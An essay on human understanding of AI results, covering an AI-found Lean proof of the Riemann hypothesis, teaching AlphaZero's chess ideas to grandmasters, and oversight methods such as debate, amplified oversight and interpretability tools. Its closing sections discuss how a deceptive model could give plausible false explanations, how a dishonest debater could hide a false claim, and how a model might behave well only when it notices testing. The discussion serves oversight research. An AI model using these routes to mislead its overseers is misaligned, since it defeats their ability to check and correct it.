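Mathematicians had a similar argument about a computer proof in the 1970s. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They argued that if some maps needed five colours, the smallest of them would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to show that the smallest such map couldn't contain any of them.

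In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician could read through and check the whole computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem. He thought that accepting it brought something like experiment into mathematics. He also thought that appealing to a computer was much like appealing to Simon, a brilliant Martian mathematician he imagined. Simon begins by publishing ordinary proofs, but later just says that a proof is too long to print and that he has verified it. Other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a reason to believe a theorem.

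Tymoczko compared accepting a computer proof to trusting Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician whose reasoning nobody could inspect. The comparison suited the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which depended on special-purpose programs that few people had examined, but it is less persuasive now. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the four-colour theorem among those with a formal proof, which software has checked down to the axioms and rules of logic. Anyone can run such a proof through another checker, or write a new one.

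However, people understand less of the Riemann proof than they did of the four-colour proof. Appel and Haken knew why their list of arrangements would settle the question. They gave the computer nearly 2,000 similar checks, much as a person can give a calculator the small multiplications in 567 × 843 and still see how the answer is put together. Some mathematicians were still disappointed, because so many separate checks didn't feel like a reason why four colours are enough. In the Riemann proof, the part people have yet to follow includes some of the main ideas.

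### Is certainty enough?

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable. Whoever proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true, and could pass those ideas on to others. A proof also let readers believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since they could in principle check the proof themselves.

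A sceptic can check the Lean proof too. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the 76,000-line version takes an hour or two to build on a fairly ordinary computer with Mathlib already installed. The sceptic would then depend on a program rather than on Alpöge, but she still couldn't follow the reasoning, and De Toffoli and Duede are right that something is missing. It seems less important whether we should therefore refuse to call it a proof. Number theorists can build on the theorem whatever we call the code, so "empty triumph" is too strong.

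A proof can also be readable without being correct. McBurnett describes a 940-page proof of the hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who wrote it without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Masullo's proof is easier to read than Alpöge's, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis is true.

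For people who care most about reliability, a certified theorem is already progress. Hales says what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". An engineer who uses a theorem in a design needs to know that it is true, but not why. Yates makes a similar case for the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof confirms more than a century of work that had assumed it.

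These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because the proof has delivered the certainty Hales describes but not the explanation De Toffoli and Duede find missing. They would disagree about what to do next only if somebody thought that certainty made explanation unnecessary. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who certified the proof, clearly don't think so, since they ended their statement by looking forward to work that would explain the proof's new ideas.

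The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture he gave that summer, that we might soon have a major result with a verified proof that no human understood well enough to explain. Alpöge released his proof three months later.

Tao reaches this warning by asking what mathematicians want from solving problems. If they wanted only solutions, the many incorrect proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that strangers email them would count as successes. So they also want each proof to be verified and readable, and they want other mathematicians to digest it by absorbing its ideas and using them in their own work. Finally, they want the result to appear in textbooks, with what Tao calls "its right proof rather than its first proof". AI has sped up finding and checking proofs much more than the later stages, and Tao expects a backlog that he calls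 "proof indigestion".

His remedy is for mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for explaining, refereeing and digesting proofs. This seems right, particularly now that an AI company may well be first. When proofs were scarce, finding one usually required somebody to understand it, so rewarding discovery also rewarded understanding. The Riemann proof shows that a proof can now be found without anyone understanding it.

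Tao also warns that a proof can be too smoothly written. In a human proof, an apology or an unusually careful lemma often shows where the author struggled, so the reader knows to slow down. An AI-polished text may make routine and difficult steps look equally easy. Tao learned a great deal from struggling through the papers of the mathematician Jean Bourgain, one of which he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. A student who reads a smooth explanation of the Riemann proof may feel that she has followed it, as people do after reading how a zipper works, but be unable to say which step was the hard one.

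### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The rewritten proof has 76,000 lines, roughly 220 times fewer than the original's 17 million, so most of the original code was unnecessary. At ten seconds a line, a person working full-time would need more than twenty years to read the original but only five or six weeks to read the rewritten version.

The unnecessary code was hard to spot. Jay reports that volunteers first tried deleting everything the final theorems didn't use, which removed at most 8 percent of the code. They also found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of the original. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, including much established mathematics that had never been written in Lean. Sernau and his colleagues had to rewrite the proof to make it so much shorter.

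But some of the reduction has little to do with making the proof easier to understand. Programmers can shorten code by packing more into each line, or by letting Lean's automatic tools fill in steps that a human reader would want to see. Sernau's team evidently didn't think the shortest version was the clearest. They released a second edition for people to read, with explanations and a guide, and it has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one.

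Line counts are also a poor guide to how long a readable account would be, because a dense line of code may need far more explanation than a simple one. Jay estimates that 76,000 lines might correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but this relies on the joke figure of 250,000 pages for the original. With the correct figure of 60,000, the same calculation gives about 310 pages.

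In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Zador argues that we feel we understand something when we can compress it into a theory small enough to run in our heads. Nobody could keep 76,000 lines in mind, but an expert could remember a few ideas and rebuild most of the lines from them, as Ruth could rebuild her mortgage calculation from one principle. The rewriting has made such ideas easier to look for, but shortening the file doesn't identify them.

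Part of the argument is already fairly clear. Bartosz Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it. The estimate sets an upper limit on certain sums over the primes, across stretches of numbers as far out as we like. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line where the real part is 1/2, its effect would show up in those stretches and contradict the limit. So there are no zeros to the right. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line, so none of them lie to the left either, and they must all lie on it.

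A reader who follows this understands why the estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis, but not yet why the estimate is true. Most of the difficulty is in proving the estimate, which draws on several advanced parts of number theory, including long chains of a construction called a theta lift. Zador's rough computer analysis suggests that the full proof has steps in 12 fields of mathematics, more than any of the four other proofs he compared it with. Few people could follow the steps in all 12 fields without help.

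Attempts to explain the proof in prose have had trouble at the same place. Within two days of the announcement, Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with Claude and two other AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, but it only reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. According to McBurnett, Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University has produced a shorter account of 73 pages, which Claude drafted under his direction and which also lists exactly which steps it takes on trust. Both guides identify their gaps, so anyone who wants to know what people have yet to work through can start from those lists.

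Specialists have also begun explaining the proof to one another. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist talk about it. Thorne researches automorphic forms and Galois representations, two of the subjects behind the hard estimate, so he is better placed than most to understand it. The turnout shows how much mathematicians want an explanation, but not how many of them could explain the proof after the talk.

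AI has also extended the result before people fully understand it. McBurnett reports that within ten days, the company Axiom had adapted the method to a broader version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, though its result still depends on three published theorems. Extending a proof to new cases is normally good evidence that mathematicians understand it. When a company does this with AI, we would have to ask which of the people involved could have predicted that the method would work for the new cases.

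### An AI proof that people understand

People can still understand a proof that an AI system found. By mid-October, AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay at least some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Riemann hypothesis* notes that, unlike other recent AI proofs, this one had already been "unpacked by human experts". Experts may need more time with the proof of the full hypothesis, which was only two weeks old at the beginning of December.

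Knowing that the Lean proof is correct can help with that work. A mathematician who gets stuck on a step in an ordinary proof may spend weeks finding out whether the author made a mistake. If she gets stuck on a step in the Lean proof, she knows that the step is right and that she is missing something. She doesn't have this assurance with a prose guide that an AI system helped to write, because the checkers have verified only the code. If the guide gives a wrong reason for a true step, she will have to find the mistake herself.

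## Chess grandmasters taught by AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, produces chess moves with no explanation, whereas a mathematician can at least read Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis line by line. It learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that people don't have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

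Earlier work gave some reason to expect that people could follow AlphaZero's ideas. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found many human chess concepts in the program's network, although nobody had put them there. But strong networks may also rely on something less familiar. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper ones.

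### Finding an idea in a network

AlphaZero's network computes thousands of numbers for each chess position, layer by layer. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each number in a layer. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

To find the weights, they used the way AlphaZero searches for a move. The program explores many possible continuations and picks the most promising. The researchers compared that continuation with a worse one and looked for weights v that satisfy

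v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's numbers at step t of the better and the worse continuation. Suppose a tiny network produced the numbers 2, 5 and 1 in the better line and 2, 3 and 4 in the worse one. The weights 0, 1 and 0 would give scores of 5 and 3, so they would pick out the middle number as something that sets the better line apart. Among all the lists that worked, the researchers chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which leaves most of the weights at zero. They reversed the inequality to find concepts that AlphaZero's plan avoids.

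Many of the candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them for concepts that another player could learn. The student was an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the full program's move in fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating a concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if the student improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

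The researchers also wanted concepts that were new to people. They extracted basic patterns from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games and on grandmasters' games, then tried to rebuild each concept from each set separately. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always rebuilt it more accurately, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2 percent of candidates would survive both stages.

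This measure of novelty compares games as AlphaZero's network represents them, so it can't show that no person has ever had the idea. Schut and colleagues say the concepts often combine known ideas in unfamiliar ways. The filtering also selected concepts for being teachable, so the grandmasters' results don't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

### Four players and 13 concepts

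For each remaining concept, the researchers found positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line scored higher on the concept than a worse line. They used these positions as puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

All four grandmasters held or had held world championship titles. Each received puzzles on a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, and first tried to solve them alone. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The researchers never told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

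| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) to solving 24 of 51 (47 percent). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small. The usual formula gives at least 0.3 for this spread of results, so the gain is less certain than they suggest.

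The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The grandmasters may have learned only that these puzzles tend to have strange-looking solutions and started searching for them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for unusual ideas. They could have tested it by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's moves in random positions, as they did with the student network. The final puzzles may also have been easier by chance, since the researchers divided them at random and each player saw only a few. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

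### A bishop that goes the long way round

In one puzzle, a grandmaster playing White moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 instead. Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3, but the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king more exposed. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This is normally a bad trade, and it would lose here without the pawn on h6, but with the pawn there White comes out ahead.

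A player who learns to find such moves has gained a skill, but not necessarily understanding. The final puzzles tested whether players could apply an idea to new cases, which Daniel couldn't do with his mortgage answer. But players didn't have to explain the idea to score well.

The players' comments show that they could explain at least some of the moves. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moved the queen to d2. The grandmaster wrote that this stops a black knight from reaching e4, guards f4 and prepares a later pawn advance that is "not natural". This explains the move's purpose, but the grandmaster wrote it with AlphaZero's continuation available and didn't say what the queen move has in common with the bishop's detour.

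Schut and colleagues also had trouble explaining the concept. They describe it as using tactical weaknesses in the opponent's position to achieve long-term and preventive goals, but admit that the connection between the two puzzles may not be obvious. The player who studied it went from solving none of its four puzzles to solving two. That player may have learned to recognise something that nobody in the study could put into words. Or the weights may not correspond to a single idea, and the player may have learned several smaller things.

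The scores can also underestimate understanding. According to the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), players sometimes named AlphaZero's move in the final test but chose another, so they got no credit for seeing it. One player disputed AlphaZero's choice on practical grounds. AlphaZero aims for the best move whoever is playing, while people also consider whether an opponent is tired or short of time. A player who rejects AlphaZero's move for a good reason may understand the position better than one who copies it.

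A better test would change the position slightly. The researchers could show the bishop puzzle once with Black's pawn on h6 and once with it on its original square, and ask each time whether White should give up the queen. Someone who had only learned from AlphaZero to favor sacrifices would probably say yes both times.

Accounts of understanding differ on whether a player who passed this test but couldn't explain the answer would understand the idea. Such a player can anticipate the effect of a change, which is most of what Grimm requires, but can't explain it in their own words, as Hills requires. Being unable to explain the idea hardly matters for winning games, but it matters a great deal for teaching, because other players could then learn the idea only from more examples.

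### Go after AlphaGo

Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones, provides evidence from many more people. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, playing one move that it estimated a person would make only one time in 10,000. Strong Go programs became publicly available the following year.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They found that players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these became associated with better play.

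*Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, also describes earlier research on Go, including a study by Choi and colleagues that dates the change more precisely. The quality of play was fairly stable until a free program came out in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, with younger players gaining more. In a natural experiment that the paper also reports, Korean players in the army, who had no access to the program, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. The army players are something like the control group that the chess study lacked, although they may also have had less time to practise.

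So people can absorb ideas that machines found first and use them unaided. But some of the improvement may come from memorising. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched a program's choices much more often since 2017, and suggests that players may be copying its solutions. A move that is new in human play could still be one the player memorised from a program before the game. To find out whether the player understands it, we would have to see how they respond when the opponent makes an unexpected reply.

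Human go players have not caught up with go programs, either. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that players now routinely use these programs in serious study, but no person has reached a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, reached 5,185. By the usual rating formula, a person would have less than one chance in a thousand of winning a game against it.

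### Putting a program's ideas into words

Schut and colleagues taught with examples partly because they had no good words for AlphaZero's concepts. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people will need new words. Chess players can discuss a position quickly because they share terms such as "fork", an attack on two pieces at once. Naming one of AlphaZero's concepts would help players compare examples and argue about them, but they would still need to learn when the concept applies.

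Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, said in a 2026 interview that people can still disagree with chess programs but have "lost the ability to explain why". Cui, Ling and Ng quote this remark in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) and try to help by turning a program's plans into written advice. They gave 30 university students chess puzzles with no advice, advice from a chess manual, or advice written by OpenAI's language model o3. They used a chess program to estimate each student's chance of winning from the final position. The highest possible average of these estimates was 0.72.

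| Opponent's replies | No advice | Manual | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program's best reply | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Whichever of up to three replies the student handled worst | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Both kinds of advice helped. The model's advice helped slightly more when the opponent played the expected moves, and the manual's helped slightly more when the opponent could depart from them. These differences are small compared with the differences among students, but they fit the idea that someone can follow good instructions without knowing what to do when they stop applying. The students could also see the advice while they played, so Cui and colleagues tested how useful it was, not what the students had learned from it.

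Language models are not yet reliable at explaining such moves. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked eight models to name features that made one move better than another. They then checked whether each feature separated good positions from bad ones the model hadn't seen. Some of the bad positions closely resembled the good ones but came after a mistake that lost the advantage. One proposed feature, a black pawn on d6, fitted the original examples but was also present after the mistake, so it couldn't explain the advantage.

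Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1 out of 100 when Press and Golubev just asked it for features. It scored 29.6 when they had it first build a collection of general chess ideas, testing each on 200,000 positions. Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods and preferred those from the second in 60 percent of 232 responses. The 95 percent interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9 percent, so they may have had no real preference. No one tested whether the explanations made them better players. But the positions that follow a mistake would make good questions for grandmasters too, since they show whether a player knows what an idea depends on.

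*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical language-model version of AlphaZero that could talk with a player, work out what the player already knows and set puzzles just beyond that level. The player could ask why another move fails, which the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study couldn't do. Kim and colleagues expect their proposed method to be hard to evaluate because every conversation would be different. It also depends on the model being a cooperative teacher.

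### Why chess is an easy case

Chess suits this kind of teaching unusually well. The rules are fixed, both players can see the whole board, and researchers can produce as many example positions as they need. Centuries of books and games record what people already know, so new ideas are easier to look for. Nobody has worked out perfect play for the whole game, so AlphaZero's moves are not proven to be best, but anyone can check them by playing on with another strong program.

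The learners were among the top 0.004 percent of ranked players and needed only a few examples to pick up a pattern. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, finds that the lines chess programs recommend are often too difficult for most players. Schut and colleagues expect that less expert players might need to be taught differently.

The method also relies on AlphaZero's comparisons of better and worse continuations, and many AI systems don't provide such clear comparisons. The researchers suggest that the method could work for other systems but haven't tried it.

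Medicine would be much harder. Suppose an AI system recommends an unusually low dose of a drug for certain patients, and researchers find a pattern inside it that seems to explain the recommendation. They could show doctors a few of these cases and test whether the doctors' choices on new cases move closer to the system's. But they can't treat the same patient twice to compare the doses, and they may have to wait years for the results. In chess, agreeing with AlphaZero more often is reasonable evidence of playing better, because AlphaZero plays better than any human. If nobody knows whether the medical system is right about the dose, doctors who agree with it more often may only have learned its mistakes.

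## Overseers who rely on AI to understand AI

People who oversee AI systems have to decide whether a system is safe to use, unlike grandmasters learning from AlphaZero. These overseers increasingly rely on other AI systems to explain what the system is doing.

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score mortgage applications. Priya, who oversees it, has an AI assistant that explains the scores. When the system turns down a nurse whose pay varies from month to month, her colleagues might claim any of three things:

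- Priya understands the scoring system. She knows that it marks down uneven pay, and she can predict without help that it would have approved the nurse if the same yearly salary had come in equal instalments.
- Priya understands the scoring system with AI help. She can't keep its forty factors in her head, but with the assistant's list in front of her she can work out what equal instalments would have done, and she knows what to ask next.
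- Priya and the assistant together have an adequate explanation. The assistant has explained the nurse's score correctly, and Priya can read the explanation aloud.

These claims are easy to confuse because the nurse hears the same correct answer whichever is true, but they justify different decisions. If Priya understands the system herself, the bank can reasonably ask her to judge applications unlike any it has tested, even when the assistant is down. If she understands it only with the assistant's help, the bank has to keep the assistant running and have someone check that it is accurate. If the bank knows only that Priya and the assistant can together produce a correct explanation, it can answer the nurse's complaint, but it has no reason to expect Priya to stop a bad decision.

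The bank might also use the system, even if nobody understood it, because its scores had predicted for years who would fall behind on payments. That can be a good reason. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But the bank would then be relying on the system's record, and it shouldn't count Priya as an additional safeguard.

### Amplified oversight

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes "amplified oversight" as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Overseers give feedback on a system's output, and developers use that feedback to train the system. The aim is for the feedback to be as good as if the overseer had "understood all of the reasons that the AI system produced that output" and could reflect on the decision without limit.

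No one could understand everything about a superhuman system, and the definition doesn't require anyone to. It compares a real overseer's feedback with that of an imaginary overseer who understands everything. If AI assistance leads the real overseer to the same verdict, her feedback meets the standard, even if she can't explain why the verdict is right. The proposal therefore aims only for good verdicts from real people, which is what an aided test measures.

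In practice, overseers would still have to understand some things themselves. DeepMind imagines an AI system that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check one, but another AI system could search it for flaws and show a lawyer a few suspect lines. She could then quickly judge whether they go against what her client wanted.

This method gives the lawyer far more understanding when she rejects a contract than when she approves one. If the AI critic finds a flaw, she can say what is wrong with the clause and how it would hurt her client, so she understands the flaw and has good grounds for rejecting the contract. If the critic finds nothing, she has read none of the contract, and her only reason to approve it is that the critic usually finds flaws when there are any. That may be a good reason to trust the critic, but it does not come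 from understanding the contract.

Debate, another method that the DeepMind paper describes, is meant to give better grounds for approval. Two copies of an AI system argue in front of a human judge, each pointing out flaws in the other's answers. If every claim in an argument depends on two more, there are 1,024 claims ten levels down, too many for the judge to check. But the debaters pursue a single chain of disputed claims, so the judge only has to settle the last one. An honest debater would follow the chain that leads to a falsehood, so an answer that survives is probably true. Much like a mathematician who trusts Lean's small proof checker, the judge would then be confident of the answer without seeing why it is right.

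Unlike Lean, debate also relies on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than lying without getting caught. This assumption can fail if a dishonest debater divides an answer into many smaller claims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. The opponent can then only guess where the mistake is.

The paper reviews experiments with mixed results. AI critiques helped people find problems in summaries and bugs in code. Skilled human debaters helped judges reach the right answer, but GPT-4 debaters did not. When Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models as judges across a wider range of tasks, debate did no better than asking the judge directly, unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. The models in these experiments were much weaker than today's, so newer debaters might do better. The gap between a person and a superhuman system is also hard to imitate.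 Researchers often do it by hiding a text from the judge, who then knows less than the debaters but can still reason as well as they can.

DeepMind warns that overseers who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI, which could remove the benefit of having a person involved. DeepMind's definition does not seem to capture that benefit, since an overseer who always defers to a correct assistant gives perfect feedback. But she is useful as a check only if she would notice when the assistant was wrong.

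### Agentic interpretability

Kim and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, want people to understand the model themselves. Researchers who try to explain how AI models work usually inspect a model's internal parts. In what Kim and colleagues call agentic interpretability, the model actively helps. Over several turns of conversation, it builds a mental model of what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help the user build a better mental model of the AI.

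In one example, developers train an AI model on the whole history of a project, including its experiments, code changes, failures and discussions. If a developer asks this model about a training run she is planning, it might infer from her questions that she hasn't heard about a similar run that failed last year, and explain what went wrong.

Kim and colleagues clearly claim that the user gains understanding. They value that understanding for its own sake as well as for its uses, because they worry that people will fall behind increasingly complex systems. A fair test would therefore take place after the conversation, with the model switched off. For example, the developer would have to predict what would happen if she repeated last year's settings but used twice as much data. Kim and colleagues recommend practical measures, such as whether people find faults in a model faster. But a developer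 could find faults faster by following the model's suggestions without understanding them.

Agentic interpretability is also least suitable for the decisions that most require understanding. Kim and colleagues accept that a conversation may miss important behaviour, especially if the model is deceptive, and they think direct inspection may be better for high-stakes uses. A model with an accurate picture of its user's beliefs could produce explanations that the user will accept whether or not they are true.

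They suggest that researchers could check what a model tells its user by talking to it while changing its internal parts, as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. If the model said that a component had nothing to do with its refusals, the researchers could switch that component off and see whether the refusals stopped. They would need to know enough to choose a component worth testing, but they wouldn't have to rely on the model's account of what the component does.

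Several people usually share the decision to release a model, but a conversation with the model mainly helps the person who has it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could write a summary at the end for others to check. The developer's colleagues might then read that last year's run failed because of bad data and believe it because the model wrote it. If only the developer could explain the failure, it would be misleading to say that the team understood it.

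### Predicting what a model will do

Both proposals assume that AI systems can give explanations that help people. One way to test this is to change a model's input and see whether someone who has read an explanation can predict the new output. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. The test resembles asking Ruth what would happen to the mortgage at a different interest rate.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tried this with 28 volunteers and OpenAI's GPT-4. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. For example, the original question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the related one whether it could outrun a sports car. In the second phase, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Hong and Roth told them to predict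 GPT-4's answer even if they thought that answer was wrong.

| How the follow-up question differed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changed a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 wrote a variation | 56% | 54% |
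| GPT-4 wrote a variation | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 wrote a variation | 58% | 58% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, which is about 15 more correct predictions in 700. The study was too small to rule out chance as the cause. The volunteers' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, although they were still wrong more than a third of the time. This resembles the inflated self-ratings of people who have just used a search engine.

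The volunteers' comments help to explain the results. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question, but they could also mislead. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of how a plausible detail can lead people to abandon a correct prediction, even though the detail doesn't determine the model's answer.

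Hong and Roth also had two language models make the predictions. The explanations improved the weaker one's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. Some of this improvement may have occurred because the models could decline to guess and the explanations made them more willing to answer. But the models' results poorly predicted how much the explanations would help people.

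Much of the other evidence comes from AI predictors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that models' explanations of their own behaviour improved other models' predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. So the explanations contain useful information about how a model decides, although a person might not be able to use it.

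*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) went beyond yes-or-no questions and tested whether a model's explanations help with predicting its news summaries and medical suggestions. They helped with the summaries but were much less satisfactory for the medical suggestions. An overseer who has found a model's explanations useful in one kind of work shouldn't assume they will be as useful in another.

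### Tools that read a model's internal activity

An overseer might hope to understand a model better by looking inside it than by asking it to explain itself. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words.

The researchers first collected thousands of examples of odd behaviour in models and found edits that changed it. One example was a short program with a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". Given 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma 3 got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, typically giving it as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 answers, so the original names had apparently misled it.

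The researchers then asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour. Sometimes it saw only the original conversation, and sometimes it could also use one of the tools:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes that activity in ordinary sentences.
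- A sparse autoencoder separates the activity into features, each with a short label.

None of the tools improved the predictions. This was also true when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools. The effects of some edits may have been impossible to predict without trying them, so it is unclear how much a perfect tool would have helped.

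The tools improved some predictions but misled the predictor in other cases. Their outputs usually mentioned both the part of the input that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but didn't connect the two. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated the connection for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed a model's behaviour. A user of the autoencoder would still have to make the connection herself, like the man in Toon's example of the plane.

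Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behaviour. These explanations helped weaker AI predictors but misled stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. A knowledgeable overseer might likewise do better relying on her own judgement than on such an explanation.

Models also seemed to have no special insight into themselves. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. If this holds for larger models, an overseer has no reason to ask a model about itself rather than another model trained to predict it.

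### Relying on a tool nobody understands

An explaining tool may be as hard to understand as the system it explains. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that lets people upload a language model and ask about it in ordinary words. Another language model rewrites the question, and the assistant sends it to a specialised program and turns the results into an explanation. This helps people who couldn't run the programs themselves. But the rewriting could change the question slightly, or the explanation could mention a cause that the program never found, and the user would still see a fluent answer.

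People don't normally have to understand an instrument to rely on it. Few nurses could explain how an electronic thermometer works, but they can trust it because someone has compared its readings with known temperatures. Independent testing could make it reasonable for overseers to trust an AI explainer in the same way. If they had to understand the explainer before using it, they might need a second explainer to understand the first, and so on without end.

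However, the tests have to resemble the way people will use the tool. A thermometer that is accurate at 35 and 42 degrees will almost certainly be accurate at 38, but the three tools in Karvonen and colleagues' study did not generalize this way. They had passed earlier tests, in which they helped identify odd behavior that researchers had secretly trained into a model. That training often left traces that stood out because they had nothing to do with the conversation. In the new study, the causes of the model's behavior were ordinary parts of the conversation, and the tools didn't help. Anyone who had trusted the tools because of the earlier tests would have expected too much of them.

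Overseers most need these tools when they can't check the answer. They can test whether the names "max" and "min" misled Gemma by renaming the inputs, but they can't so easily find out whether a model behaved well only because it had noticed that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic has used such tools on this question, usually with warnings about how far to trust them. They think success on questions with known answers would be a reason for more trust, and failure a bad sign for harder questions. This seems right, although a tool could pass every test with a known answer and still fail where nobody can check.

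The explainer may also share the errors of the system it explains. Suppose Priya's assistant and the scoring system were trained on the same records, in which postcodes are closely linked to ethnicity. The assistant may describe a low score for a certain postcode as a sensible response to risk. Asking a second assistant trained on the same records wouldn't help much, because it may make the same mistake. Debate between two copies of one model has the same weakness.

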